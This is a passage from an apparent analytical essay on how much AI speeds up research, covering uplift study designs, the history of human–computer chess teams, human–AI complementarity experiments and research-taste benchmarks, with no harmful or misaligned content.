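| Everyone does one task with an older or newer model | The task and the human time allowed | Too low as uplift over no AI, if the older model already helps; too high for a whole job, if the task suits AI | Moderate; about $19,000 in pay for 16 people |
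| People do set tasks with AI, and testers estimate the time without it | The tasks and the estimates | Either direction for total uplift; smaller for comparisons between models | About $10,000 per model, perhaps ten times more with specialists |
| Staff report their own gains | The questions | Probably too high | Low |
| A language model estimates time saved from transcripts | The model and its instructions | Usually too high | Low, if the company keeps transcripts |
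| A company tracks time, staff and spending | The definitions | Either direction, because many things affect the records | Low for most records, higher for time tracking |

METR's new design is the best of these for finding out whether a new model helps more than the last one, provided it covers more than one task. None of the designs gives a good estimate of total uplift. The late-2025 trial gives a probable lower bound and transcripts give a rough upper bound, but the trial studied open-source developers and the transcripts came from METR's own staff, so the bounds apply to different groups. A company could narrow the range by using both methods on the same researchers.

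METR's fixed task could also test the transcript method. If someone with Fable 5 and someone with Opus 4.6 produce scripts that run equally fast, reaching that result without AI would take the same time, so a language model reading their transcripts should estimate the same time for both. If its estimate is higher for whoever produced more code, it is probably also overestimating the time saved on ordinary work, where nobody knows the right answer.

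## What happened to human–computer teams in chess?

None of these designs can show how long people will keep adding something to what AI does alone. Chess has more than twenty years of results on that question. Chess engines, which search for and rate moves, definitely overtook the best human players in about 2005, according to *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018). For roughly another decade, people working with engines still seemed to do a little better than engines alone.

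A centaur, or human–computer team, shows *complementarity* when it does better than both the person alone and the computer alone. Research may or may not resemble chess, but in chess we can follow complementarity from its beginning almost to its end.

### León, 1998

Garry Kasparov was world champion when he lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. He then proposed that people and machines play as partners, which he called Advanced Chess. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), he describes the aim as the highest level of chess ever played.

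Kasparov played the first match between human–computer teams against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998. It consisted of six games, with an hour for each player, according to History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event*. The players could consult only a database of past games in the third and fourth games, and only engines in the other four. The match ended 3–3. About a month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at quick chess without computers, as Hartston (1998) reported in *Chess*. Kasparov explained the difference by saying that the machine had cancelled his advantage in calculating tactics.

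Six games are not much evidence for that. A year later Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1 in the second León match, according to The Independent's *Chess*, so giving both players an engine clearly didn't make everyone equal. No computer played alone in either match, so neither could show whether a team was better than its engine.

### The amateurs who won in 2005

Computers playing alone entered the PAL/CSS Freestyle tournament, which the software company ChessBase ran on its server in May and June 2005. Players could use any human or electronic help, or let an engine play by itself. Each side had an hour per game plus 15 seconds per move.

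The favourites in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament were two Hydra machines with special chess hardware, one with 16 processors and the other with 32. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that both were eliminated in the main event. Six of the eight quarter-finalists were titled players with computers. Only one was an engine playing alone, and the grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev eliminated it with a weaker machine. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) tentatively concluded that the strongest chess player in the world was a grandmaster with a computer.

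Four days later, two amateurs won the tournament. Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen had US ratings of 1685 and 1398, which are ordinary for club players. With three home computers, they beat the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov and a strong colleague 2.5–1.5 in the final. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) mentions a rumour that Kasparov had been helping them, which he denied.

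Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process could beat a strong computer and, more remarkably, a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

Several results supported the first half of this claim. The second half rested mostly on one team, Cramton and Stephen, who won the final with a single win and three draws. But they had also won the qualifier and the main event by a full point each, so luck in the final can't fully explain their success.

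Their later results support a more modest version of the claim. Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, includes a rating list for freestyle players on the Elo scale, where a player rated *d* points above an opponent should score

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

points per game, counting a draw as half. After 65 games, Cramton and Stephen's team stood at 2616, 33rd on the list. Two grandmasters, Tony Kosten and Petr Hába, had 2560, so the amateurs should have scored about 58% against either. Vasik Rajlich, an international master (the title below grandmaster) who wrote the engine Rybka, had 2740, and the amateurs should have scored only 33% against his team. They really could compete with grandmasters, but the best team combined good chess with an exceptional knowledge of engines.

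### Did chess skill help?

The economist Tyler Cowen used freestyle chess in *Average Is Over* (2013) as a model of how people would work with intelligent machines. An article republished by Optum cites Cowen as saying that some grandmasters do badly because they trust their own judgement over the machine's. It contrasts them with the engineer Anson Williams's successful three-person team, whose members did not consider themselves accomplished players.

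Tournament results partly support this. Nickel (2007) reports in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* that about 20 of the 112 entrants in the sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle event, held in June 2007, had international titles. Three international masters scored the 5.5 points out of eight needed to qualify for the final, but no grandmaster did.

Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*, compared the same players in conventional, centaur and engine tournaments. They found that skill at working with an engine was unrelated, or even negatively related, to traditional chess ability. The engine replaced the skills that win conventional games, and a new skill in using engines became valuable.

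A negative relation could be a selection effect, even if knowing chess doesn't make anyone worse at working with an engine. Suppose half of all players are good at chess, half are good with engines, and the two skills are independent. If people enter centaur tournaments only when they have at least one of these skills, every entrant who is bad at chess will be good with engines, but only half of the entrants who are good at chess will be. Chess skill would then look harmful even though it made no difference.

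Krakowski and colleagues also found lasting differences in how well people used engines. Patrik Schoupal's team was third on the rating list in July 2007, fourth after 18 rounds of a large tournament in 2014, and still among the best performers in 2017. This suggests that people contributed something, since players who merely copied an engine's moves should differ only by luck. But better computers and opening preparation could also explain part of these differences.

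### How long did teams stay ahead?

The advantage of human–computer teams depended on how much time people had. The second PAL/CSS event, in spring 2006, used shorter time limits, and four of the eight finalists were lone engines. The organisers went back to an hour per game for the third event to give people more time to analyse.

By June 2007, a well-prepared engine could already keep up with most human–computer teams, and about half of the field let engines play automatically. Mission Control, a 32-processor machine running Rybka alone, came first in the main event with 6.5 points out of eight, though in the final, three weeks later, it came sixth of ten. Nickel credits the centaurs' success to their openings and attacks, but Dennis Breder, who tied for second, played only two of his nine games as a centaur and left the rest to his engine.

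The best direct comparison comes from the Freestyle Battle of 2014, a 30-player round-robin held from February to April. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) counted 96 games between centaurs (human–computer teams) and lone engines in the first 18 rounds. The centaurs won 24, lost 13 and drew 59, a score of 53.5–42.5.

The centaurs scored 56%, but they had the white pieces, and therefore the first move, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65% with White and 44% with Black. Giving the two colours equal weight reduces their score to 54%, an advantage of about 31 Elo points. If we treat the games as independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 49% to 60%, so the centaurs were probably, but not certainly, better.

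The result also varied with the engine. The centaurs only broke even over 30 games against Cryptic, a private engine running on 16 or 20 processor cores, but scored 58% against the other engines. A person could therefore make up for an ordinary engine or computer, but these results show no advantage over the best lone machine in the tournament. *AI Chess* says that engines had surpassed centaurs by 2014, which is a stronger claim than these results support. A centaur team led by Anson Williams won the tournament with 20.5 points from 29 games, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014).

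By spring 2017, centaurs (human–computer teams) and engines played almost equally well. Juan Molina, a regular competitor, rated everyone's performance in that year's Ultimate Challenge in *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, which he wrote under the name Ozymandias. Of the players with at least 19 games, the top two were engines, rated 2600 and 2594, and the next three were centaurs, rated between 2587 and 2589. Ratings based on about 20 games have a margin of error of around 50 points, so the order of these five isn't meaningful. In *$20,000 ICUC*, a forum discussion of the event, Molina agreed that centaurs still played better than engines, but thought the difference was so small that it no longer mattered.

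| Date | Tournament | Centaurs and lone engines | Share of games drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2005 | First PAL/CSS | Last lone engine out in the quarter-finals | – |
| June 2007 | Sixth PAL/CSS, final | Best-known lone engine sixth of ten | 62% |
| February–March 2014 | Freestyle Battle, first 18 rounds | Centaurs score 56%, or 54% with equal colours | 67% |
| Spring 2017 | Ultimate Challenge | Best engines and centaurs within 13 Elo points | About 89% |

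In tournaments that included engines playing alone, human–computer teams showed an advantage from 2005 to about 2014, but it had nearly or completely disappeared by 2017.

### What people added, and why it shrank

Cramton and Stephen usually started with at most three candidate moves, taken from their own experience or from moves their engines agreed on. They each explored different lines, and when one found something promising, they compared how the engines Shredder 8 and Fritz 8 evaluated it. According to ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), they had studied how each engine evaluated certain types of position, so they had some idea which to trust. Sometimes they overruled both. In the decisive game of the final, nearly all their engines recommended advancing a pawn on move 23, but the team moved the queen instead, to make it harder for Dobrov to advance his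 central pawns.

A second engine is useful only if it is sometimes right when the first is wrong. From 2007 to 2010, Rybka was so dominant that comparing engines became less important. The practice had revived by 2014, when Stockfish, Houdini and Komodo had different strengths. But as engines improve, they disagree less often about moves that affect the result, and players also tend to choose the same engine. In *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*, a discussion that included Williamson (2023), another commenter joked that the tournament consisted of 17 versions of Stockfish.

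*Directing the search.* An engine can search only so far ahead, and it misjudges a position if something decisive happens just beyond that limit. Players call this the horizon effect, and it cost Mission Control a game in the first round of the 2007 final. On Mission Control's hardware, Rybka typically searched about 21 plies (moves by one side) deep. On move 24 the opponent, a centaur team, made a quiet bishop move that worked only because of a sacrifice six moves later, which was still beyond Rybka's horizon. Shortly after Mission Control's 26th move, Rybka had searched far enough to find the sacrifice, and Mission Control resigned.

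People can help an engine search further ahead by playing a few likely moves on the analysis board and starting the search from there. In one game from 2014, Black had a winning check that several engines rated as a draw. In later tests on a four-core computer, Houdini took 80 minutes to show the first faint sign that the check was better, and Stockfish took three minutes to find it. When someone entered the check and the next few obvious moves by hand, Stockfish found the winning idea within about half a minute.

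In this example, the person's help saves Stockfish about two and a half minutes. An engine that searched six times as fast would find the move in half a minute without help. In the actual game, Erdogan Günes didn't give his engines that help. He thought for three and a half minutes, trusted their rating of the position, and drew.

Stephen had tested one line of the Sicilian Defence in hundreds of engine games before the 2005 final. When that line came up in the third game, his team played its first 16 moves so quickly that it had two minutes more on its clock than at the start, while Dobrov had used about six minutes. Openings were still the main strength of human–computer teams in 2014, when 20 of their 24 wins against engines came with White. Nickel concludes that their advantage almost vanished if they gained nothing from the opening.

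Computers gradually took over this work too. Thomas Zipproth, who maintained a computer-generated opening book called Cerebellum, wrote in *$20,000 ICUC* that around the beginning of 2016 he had noticed that almost any difficult opening position could now be solved by calculating more lines and adding lost games to the book. By 2017, most wins in the Ultimate Challenge came from errors in somebody's book or from weak opponents.

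Opening books also complicate the comparison between teams and engines, because people had prepared the books that "lone" engines used. Mission Control's operator, Sujay Jagannathan, had entered the previous event with similar hardware under another name and finished second to last in the final. He credited his later success to a better book, fewer engine bugs and some luck. The results in the table therefore measure what a person added during the game and exclude what people contributed beforehand, much as an agent's autonomous score excludes the work of whoever wrote its instructions.

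Humans on these teams could correct the known mistakes of engines, which in 2005 were poor at long-term planning. In his quarter-final against the lone engine, Kosyrev fixed two white pawns on dark squares on move 17, which restricted White's bishop. This won the endgame more than twenty moves later. The commentator doubted that a computer could have planned so far ahead.

Engines were also weak in endgames, but tablebases, which store the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left, removed much of this weakness. Cramton and Stephen had tablebases for all positions with five pieces and some with six. By 2022, players were using tablebases for seven. In 2017, Zipproth still listed very closed positions, fortresses (positions that a player can hold despite having less material) and some endgames as problems that more calculation could not solve, but said they came up too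 rarely to matter much.

### When people cost more than they add

A person can also make a game worse. *Ozymandia on the Importance of Blunders* (Molina, 2014) lists five games in the Freestyle Battle where a blunder clearly changed the result. One was an engine bug, and the other four were human errors, including two mouse slips and a mistyped move. Ten more games had blunders whose effect was less certain. The full tournament had 435 games, so human error clearly changed the result in about 1% of them.

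In 2014 the people in the tournament easily made up for their mouse slips, since the centaurs' score against engines already includes the points lost that way. But mouse slips don't become rarer as engines improve. If a person's good ideas gain a centaur four points per hundred games and slips lose it half a point, the person is a clear help. Once the ideas gain less than half a point, the engine does better alone. Zipproth warned in 2017 that with so many draws, human and technical errors would dominate the results. Software that asked players to confirm their moves could prevent some slips, so the points lost to them are weak evidence about people's judgement.

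The writer Gwern Branwen preserves many reports on these tournaments on his website. avturchin (2018), in *Gwern about centaurs*, summarises Branwen's view as a prediction that no useful human–machine combination will last more than ten years, because people soon become only a liability. When a commenter objected that chess is too simple to generalise from, Branwen replied that Cowen and Kasparov had generalised from it.

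Ten years is about right for the period from 2005 to 2014 or 2017, when teams and lone engines played in the same tournaments. It would be too short if teams already had an advantage in 1998, which seems likely, though nobody tested it at León. The word "liability" is harder to justify. In 2017 the best teams were level with the best lone engines, so people no longer added a measurable amount, but nobody had shown that they made the engines worse on average.

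### Does the human add nothing, or too little to see?

Correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move, still allowed engines after most freestyle tournaments had ended. It gives people the most time to contribute, but almost every game is now a draw. In the 25th world championship final, which began around 2009, 75% of games were drawn, according to figures from the Correspondence Chess League of America. The share rose to 88% in the 27th final and 93% in the 30th.

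The 32nd final, from 2020 to 2022, had 119 draws in 136 games, or 87.5%. *32nd ICCF WC statistics* shows that one player lost 13 of the 17 decisive games. Excluding his games, 116 of 120 were draws, or 97%. In the 33rd final, the first 55 games to finish were all draws, partly because players often agree to quick draws but play on when they have winning chances.

We would expect a high draw rate if chess is a draw with correct play and both sides hardly ever make a losing mistake. Draws have also become more common among people playing without computers. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) notes that 75% of the games in the 1886 world championship match were decisive, compared with less than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches.

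But draws don't show whether people helped produce them. If a person catches some of an engine's losing mistakes, having people on both sides makes draws *more* common. In the Freestyle Battle, 72.5% of games between two centaurs were drawn, compared with about 60% of games between centaurs and engines. That fits with people preventing mistakes, but the centaurs could also have been more evenly matched. Every player in a correspondence final is a person who can use an engine, so these tournaments have no engines playing alone for comparison.

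A person can make a real contribution to a team that disappears from the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engine playing alone makes a losing mistake in 20% of its games, and that a person working with it prevents half of those mistakes. If we ignore games in which both sides go wrong, the team wins 20% of its games against the lone engine and loses 10%, for a score of 55%. It would take about 230 games to have an 80% chance of detecting this advantage at the usual significance level.

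Now suppose the engine improves until it makes a losing mistake in only 2% of games. The person still prevents half of these mistakes, so is as good as before at catching them, but the team's score falls to 50.5%. Detecting an advantage that small would take about 2,350 games, which is more than 17 correspondence finals of 136 games each. The roughly 20 games per player in a tournament like the Ultimate Challenge would be too few to distinguish this person from one who added nothing.

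Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd final on a tie-break with two wins and 14 draws, is sure that people still contribute. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship*, Edwards (2023) writes that his new opening ideas and long manoeuvres were checked by computer but "human inspired and directed". He thinks engines are still weak at long-term planning when the pawns are locked, especially as the opening ends.

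Edwards's best example comes from a game against Sergey Osipov that he badly wanted to win. To make progress, he had to force Osipov to move one pawn forward by one square, without running into the rule that allows a draw after 50 moves without a capture or pawn move. This took him 38 moves, in a sequence that he says no computer would have considered. The game still ended in a draw after 119 moves, as Edwards recounts in a passage quoted in *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American*. If he is right about the engines, he did something they couldn't, but it didn't affect the tournament standings. He is also judging his own work, and a stronger engine may find a quicker way to force the pawn forward or show that the pawn move didn't matter.

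Judging individual moves instead of results could reveal contributions that draws hide. Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later engine, Stockfish 4, to compare 850 performances from the PAL/CSS tournaments with performances by computers alone in the same years. The freestyle players chose Stockfish's preferred move more often and took 85 of the top 100 places on that measure, but their average error was slightly larger than the computers'. So even in 2005–2008, when teams were winning tournaments, their advantage in move quality depended on the measure used.

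Another option is to start games from openings that aren't so close to a draw. Zipproth suggested requiring everyone to play risky openings such as the King's Gambit with both colours. If centaurs then beat lone engines, people would still be adding something that can no longer be seen in ordinary games. If they scored 50% over several thousand such games, it would be reasonable to conclude that people add nothing. Until someone runs that test, the results support only the narrower conclusion that whatever people still add during a game is too small to change the result very often.

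## When does a person still improve on what AI does alone?

By 2017 chess engines made so few losing mistakes that a person could add very little. Whether researchers reach the same point with an AI that can already do the job depends on whether they know or notice things it misses and recognise when to overrule it. To improve the result, their help must also outweigh the delay and new mistakes it brings.

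Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer corrects half of its errors but also overturns 10% of its correct answers. Out of 100 answers, the reviewer fixes 5 of the 10 wrong ones and spoils 9 of the 90 right ones, so the team is right 86% of the time. The AI would do better alone, even though the reviewer knows things it doesn't.

More generally, if the AI is right with probability *a*, and the reviewer corrects a fraction *c* of its errors and spoils a fraction *f* of its correct answers, the team's accuracy is

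$$a(1-f) + (1-a)c,$$

which is higher than *a* only if

$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

If an AI is right 90% of the time, a reviewer improves its accuracy only if they are more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one. The reviewer in the example is only five times as likely. A more careful reviewer, who still corrects half of the errors but overturns only 2% of the right answers, would raise the accuracy to 93.2%. But if the AI is right 99% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than 99 times as likely, and the same careful reviewer would lower the accuracy to 97.5%.

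Accuracy can be the wrong measure because some mistakes do much more harm than others. Suppose the 100 answers are experimental results, each error that gets through wastes 20 hours, and each overturned result takes an hour to recheck. The first reviewer saves 100 hours by catching five errors. Rechecking the 14 overturned results takes 14 hours, and reading all 100 at half an hour each takes another 50, so the review saves 36 hours overall.

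When the AI is fast, the delay from involving a person can matter more than errors. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) describes an August 2025 experiment in which Anthropic staff who weren't robotics experts had to program a robot dog. According to AI Beat's *project fetch phase two* (2026), the team without AI took 361 minutes on the four tasks that every team completed, and the team with Claude Opus 4.1 took 181. In the follow-up, Claude Opus 4.7 did the same tasks alone in under ten minutes. No team used Opus 4.7, so we don't know whether people would have helped it. But someone who spent five minutes approving its work on each task would have tripled the total time.

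### When the person and the AI know the same things

A second opinion is worth little if it comes from the same evidence as the first. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of an AI's information *A* to a person who already has information *H* as

$$v(A \mid H) = v(A, H) - v(H),$$

where *v* is how much the best possible use of some information improves a decision. We can turn this around to get the value of the person to the AI, *v*(*A*, *H*) − *v*(*A*). A brilliant researcher who has read only what the AI has read might add almost nothing by this measure, while a junior colleague who knows that last month's data were mislabelled could add a lot. Advice on method is another example of useful information, and agents on ASI-Bench did far better when someone supplied the full procedure.

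These values assume that people use the information perfectly. Amin and colleagues study a common mistake called correlation neglect, where a person treats the AI's opinion as independent evidence even though both opinions rest partly on the same facts. For example, a log from a failed training run might suggest that a bad learning rate is four times as likely as a software bug, a probability of 80%. The AI reads the same log and reaches the same conclusion. If the researcher counts that as a second piece of evidence, the odds become 16 to 1 and the probability 94%. The researcher may then skip the test that would have found the bug.

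In Amin and colleagues' model, the best arrangement depends on how much the person's information overlaps with the AI's. If the overlap is large, the person's misuse of the AI's advice does so much harm that a team is never the best choice, and the work should pass directly from the person alone to the AI alone as the AI improves. If the overlap is small, a team is best for a while. In both cases, the AI alone eventually becomes the best choice if it keeps improving and people don't get better at using it.

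Teams do best when the person and the AI make different mistakes. Byun and Wilder (2026) prove in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* that if the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the person's, some strategies guarantee better decisions on average. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups of people and AI systems were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone because human and AI errors tended to cancel out.

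A doctor who consults a model may get much less out of it. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to a language model had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The two studies used different cases and aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that doctors and models can have complementary knowledge that individual doctors fail to use, perhaps because they don't know when to believe the model.

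### What experiments on teams have found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers, which gave 370 comparisons. Every experiment measured how well people alone, AI alone and the two together performed. The paper uses Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations, to put different tasks on one scale.

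The human-AI teams beat people alone by 0.64, but they did worse than the better of the two partners working alone by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). AI can therefore give people a large uplift even when the people make its results worse. A study that doesn't test the AI alone, such as METR's fixed-task pilot, can measure the uplift but not whether people made the AI's results worse.

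Teams scored 0.27 below the better partner when people had to choose between fixed options, but 0.19 above when they had to create something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks could be chance, since it rests on only 34 comparisons (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.48), but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creative tasks the person can supply the idea while the AI does the routine parts. In most of the decision experiments, the AI made a complete decision and the person then accepted or rejected it. Only three of the experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance.

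It mattered even more who was better alone. If the person was better, the team beat both partners by 0.46. If the AI was better, the team did worse than the AI by 0.54. One group of researchers used the same set-up to test people on fake hotel reviews and on pictures of birds, with an AI that was right 73% of the time on both:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
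| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

By the earlier formula, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors about birds and changed at least 5% of its correct answers about the reviews to wrong ones. The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, so the difference came from how much people knew and how well they could tell when the AI was wrong.

These experiments are old by AI standards. The papers appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and most of the systems were traditional models that classify or predict, not language models that write text and code. In October, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI. It includes 420 papers, but only 54 experiments, with 171 comparisons, tested the AI alone. Teams of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two working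 alone, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out unusual experiments reduces this shortfall to 0.20.

Teams in the newer studies did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although other features of those experiments could explain this. AI agents selected the papers for the analysis and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only a small sample by hand. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the models were probably out of date by the time the papers appeared. Results varied a lot around the average, and some combinations clearly did better than either partner. The analysis is therefore good evidence that adding a person doesn't automatically help, but poor evidence about any particular research team.

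### Novices who did worse than their models

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested people who knew much less than the AI. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. The novices either had only the internet or could also use several language models from 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, later in the study, Claude Opus 4.

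Access to the models raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds, and the accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.4. On three of the four tests with results from experts, the novices with AI also beat the experts, who had worked without it. The models often did better still when nobody was helping them:

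| Test | Novices with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25% | 49% |
| LAB-Bench | 42% | 61% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41% | 41% (average model) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | 21% (best model) |

Comparing the novices with the best model is a little unfair, because they didn't know in advance which model that would be. Humanity's Last Exam is the clearest case of novices improving on what AI did alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model helps more on open-ended problems. But a few participants found questions from the exam posted online in full, so the exam result is less certain than the others.

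About 83% of the novices with AI tried to verify the models' answers, but those who deferred more to the models tended to do better, as we would expect if novices couldn't reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. A researcher who has worked on a training program for years is in a very different position. The study shows that a person can gain a lot from AI and still be the weaker part of the team, but not that this is true of AI researchers.

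### Is research like chess?

Axios' *AI's "centaur phase" consumes Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has applied the chess analogy to software engineering. He says the field is in a "centaur phase" that may be "very brief", perhaps only a few years. The analogy works for AI research only if research resembles chess in the ways that made people unnecessary, such as having fixed rules, one agreed goal and a quick result.

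Because the rules are fixed, a chess engine can work out where a move leads without playing it. Nobody can calculate exactly what a new training method will do, so someone has to run the experiment, though models can partly predict the result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 machine learning experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The models have closed about half of the gap between the error from guessing that the score will be the same as last time and the lowest error that random variation allows. As long as predictions are this imperfect, a person who can tell that an experiment isn't worth running saves scarce computing power, whereas in chess a faster computer could often replace that kind of hint.

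A bigger difference between chess and research is that chess has a fixed goal, while researchers have to decide what to work on and what would count as success. Anthropic gave a group of agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had taken about a week to close 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined working time, and the computing cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

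TasteVal suggests that AI may do worse at research when it lacks a clear measure of success. On each of its eight machine learning problems, the tested model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent writes the code. Jaffe and Sherburn compare how much computing the model and the best human expert need to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). When they hid the scoring method from an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, on four of the problems, its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert's to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be chance, and no expert tried the versions with hidden scoring, so people might have lost just as much.

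TasteVal provides the problem, so it can't test whether AI chooses good ones. The evidence on that is weaker and less favourable to AI. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models recent papers on language processing and asked for small follow-up experiments. A panel of AI judges, including two of the six models, rated 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new. But there was no evidence that the proposals the agents ranked first were better than the ones they had written down first. The agents also tended to have the same ideas. For one paper, all eight runs of the four larger models began by proposing the same check of an argument in the appendix.

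*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals from AI agents with what human researchers later published in the same areas. The proposals matched later human ideas only 18% as well as human communities did, and using up to 17 times as many agents didn't close the gap. The agents were better at finding the directions people would take than the concrete approaches. The result suggests that people still think of things AI doesn't, which is one requirement for a useful human-AI team. It doesn't prove that the agents' ideas were worse, since a good idea that no human pursued would count as a mismatch.

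People at AI developers seem to be moving towards this kind of work. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a case study by the developers of a model of that name, looked at 769 task records from 56 participants and found that human effort was concentrating on deciding what is worth pursuing and how evidence should guide the research. Kanke also cites a METR risk assessment that found no evidence of four leading companies relying on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. That could mean people are better at these decisions, or just that companies don't want to hand them over.

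The third difference is how long it takes to find out whether a choice was good. A chess engine can play itself thousands of times overnight, but it may take months to learn whether a research project was a good idea. AI therefore gets less practice at choosing projects than at choosing chess moves. But people get little practice too. A researcher who finishes four projects a year has seen only 40 outcomes after ten years, and many of those depended partly on luck.

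The best experts still seem to be better than AI at judging noisy results. In TasteVal, the people who made the strongest attempts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the number that sets the random choices in a run). The experts' advantage may not last long, because a researcher could tell the model to repeat its experiments.

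### Do the differences only delay the same outcome?

Anthropic replies that research taste, the judgement of which problems and experiments are worthwhile, may be just another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. It compares taste to explaining why a joke is funny, which models used to fail at. It adds that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, so great ideas may matter less than people think.

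Anthropic also tested this directly, using 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best of April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when the person's decision could have been better, so these percentages don't show that models have better judgement than people. The increase between models is more informative, since all of them were tested on the same moments.

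TasteVal gives the strongest support for the reply. The best models' efficiency at designing experiments has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has doubled only about every 14.6 months over both periods. Jaffe and Sherburn also found that none of the 540 AI solutions they classified had a major component that wasn't already in the literature. But none of the human experts' solutions did either, so this isn't evidence of a human advantage.

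For experiments with a clear score, then, the differences from chess look like a delay, possibly a short one. It is much less certain that AI is getting better at choosing problems as quickly. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found that more sophisticated agent software and access to more literature did little to close the gap with human researchers. Even GPT-5.4 explored a narrower range of areas than human researchers did, although those areas had about as much potential impact as the areas of later human work. Neither this study nor *IdeaTaste* shows how quickly newer models might catch up.

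Even if AI becomes better than people at every part of research, people may still be useful for a while. In chess, teams of humans and engines kept a small advantage over engines alone for about ten years after engines had overtaken the best players. Opus 5.5 beat experts working alone on TasteVal, but nobody tested an expert working with Opus 5.5. Such a pair might still do better than Opus 5.5 alone, as human-engine teams did in chess in 2005 but no longer did by 2017.

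How long the advantage lasts depends on how fast the AI improves. The careful reviewer from earlier, who catches half of the errors and spoils 2% of the correct answers, helps until the AI's error rate falls from 10% to about 3.8%. That takes nearly a year and a half if the error rate halves every year, and about four months if it halves every three months. The time would be shorter if the remaining errors were harder to spot, and longer if the reviewer got better at knowing when to leave the AI's answers alone.

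## When does handing over whole tasks become the main source of speedup?

Even if a researcher can still improve every result an agent produces, they can look at only so many in a day. Researchers who steer an agent throughout a task can't do much more than one task at a time, so their working hours limit how much gets done. If they hand over whole tasks instead, they can start the next one while the agent is still working on the previous one.

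### Human attention as the limit

Suppose a researcher works eight hours a day on tasks that each take four hours without AI, so they finish two a day. If an agent does the work but each task needs an hour of the researcher's attention, they finish eight. At 15 minutes of attention per task, they finish 32.

With assistance, longer tasks take more of the researcher's attention because the researcher is there throughout. If steering takes a quarter of the time the job would take by hand, the speedup is 4x whether the job is an hour or a week long. With delegation, most of the researcher's attention goes to writing the request and reviewing the result. If those take an hour together, the speedup is 4x on a four-hour job and 40x on a 40-hour job. Real speedups from delegation won't grow that fast, because a week's work takes longer to review than an afternoon's and agents fail more often at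 long jobs, but they still have much more room to grow than speedups from assistance.

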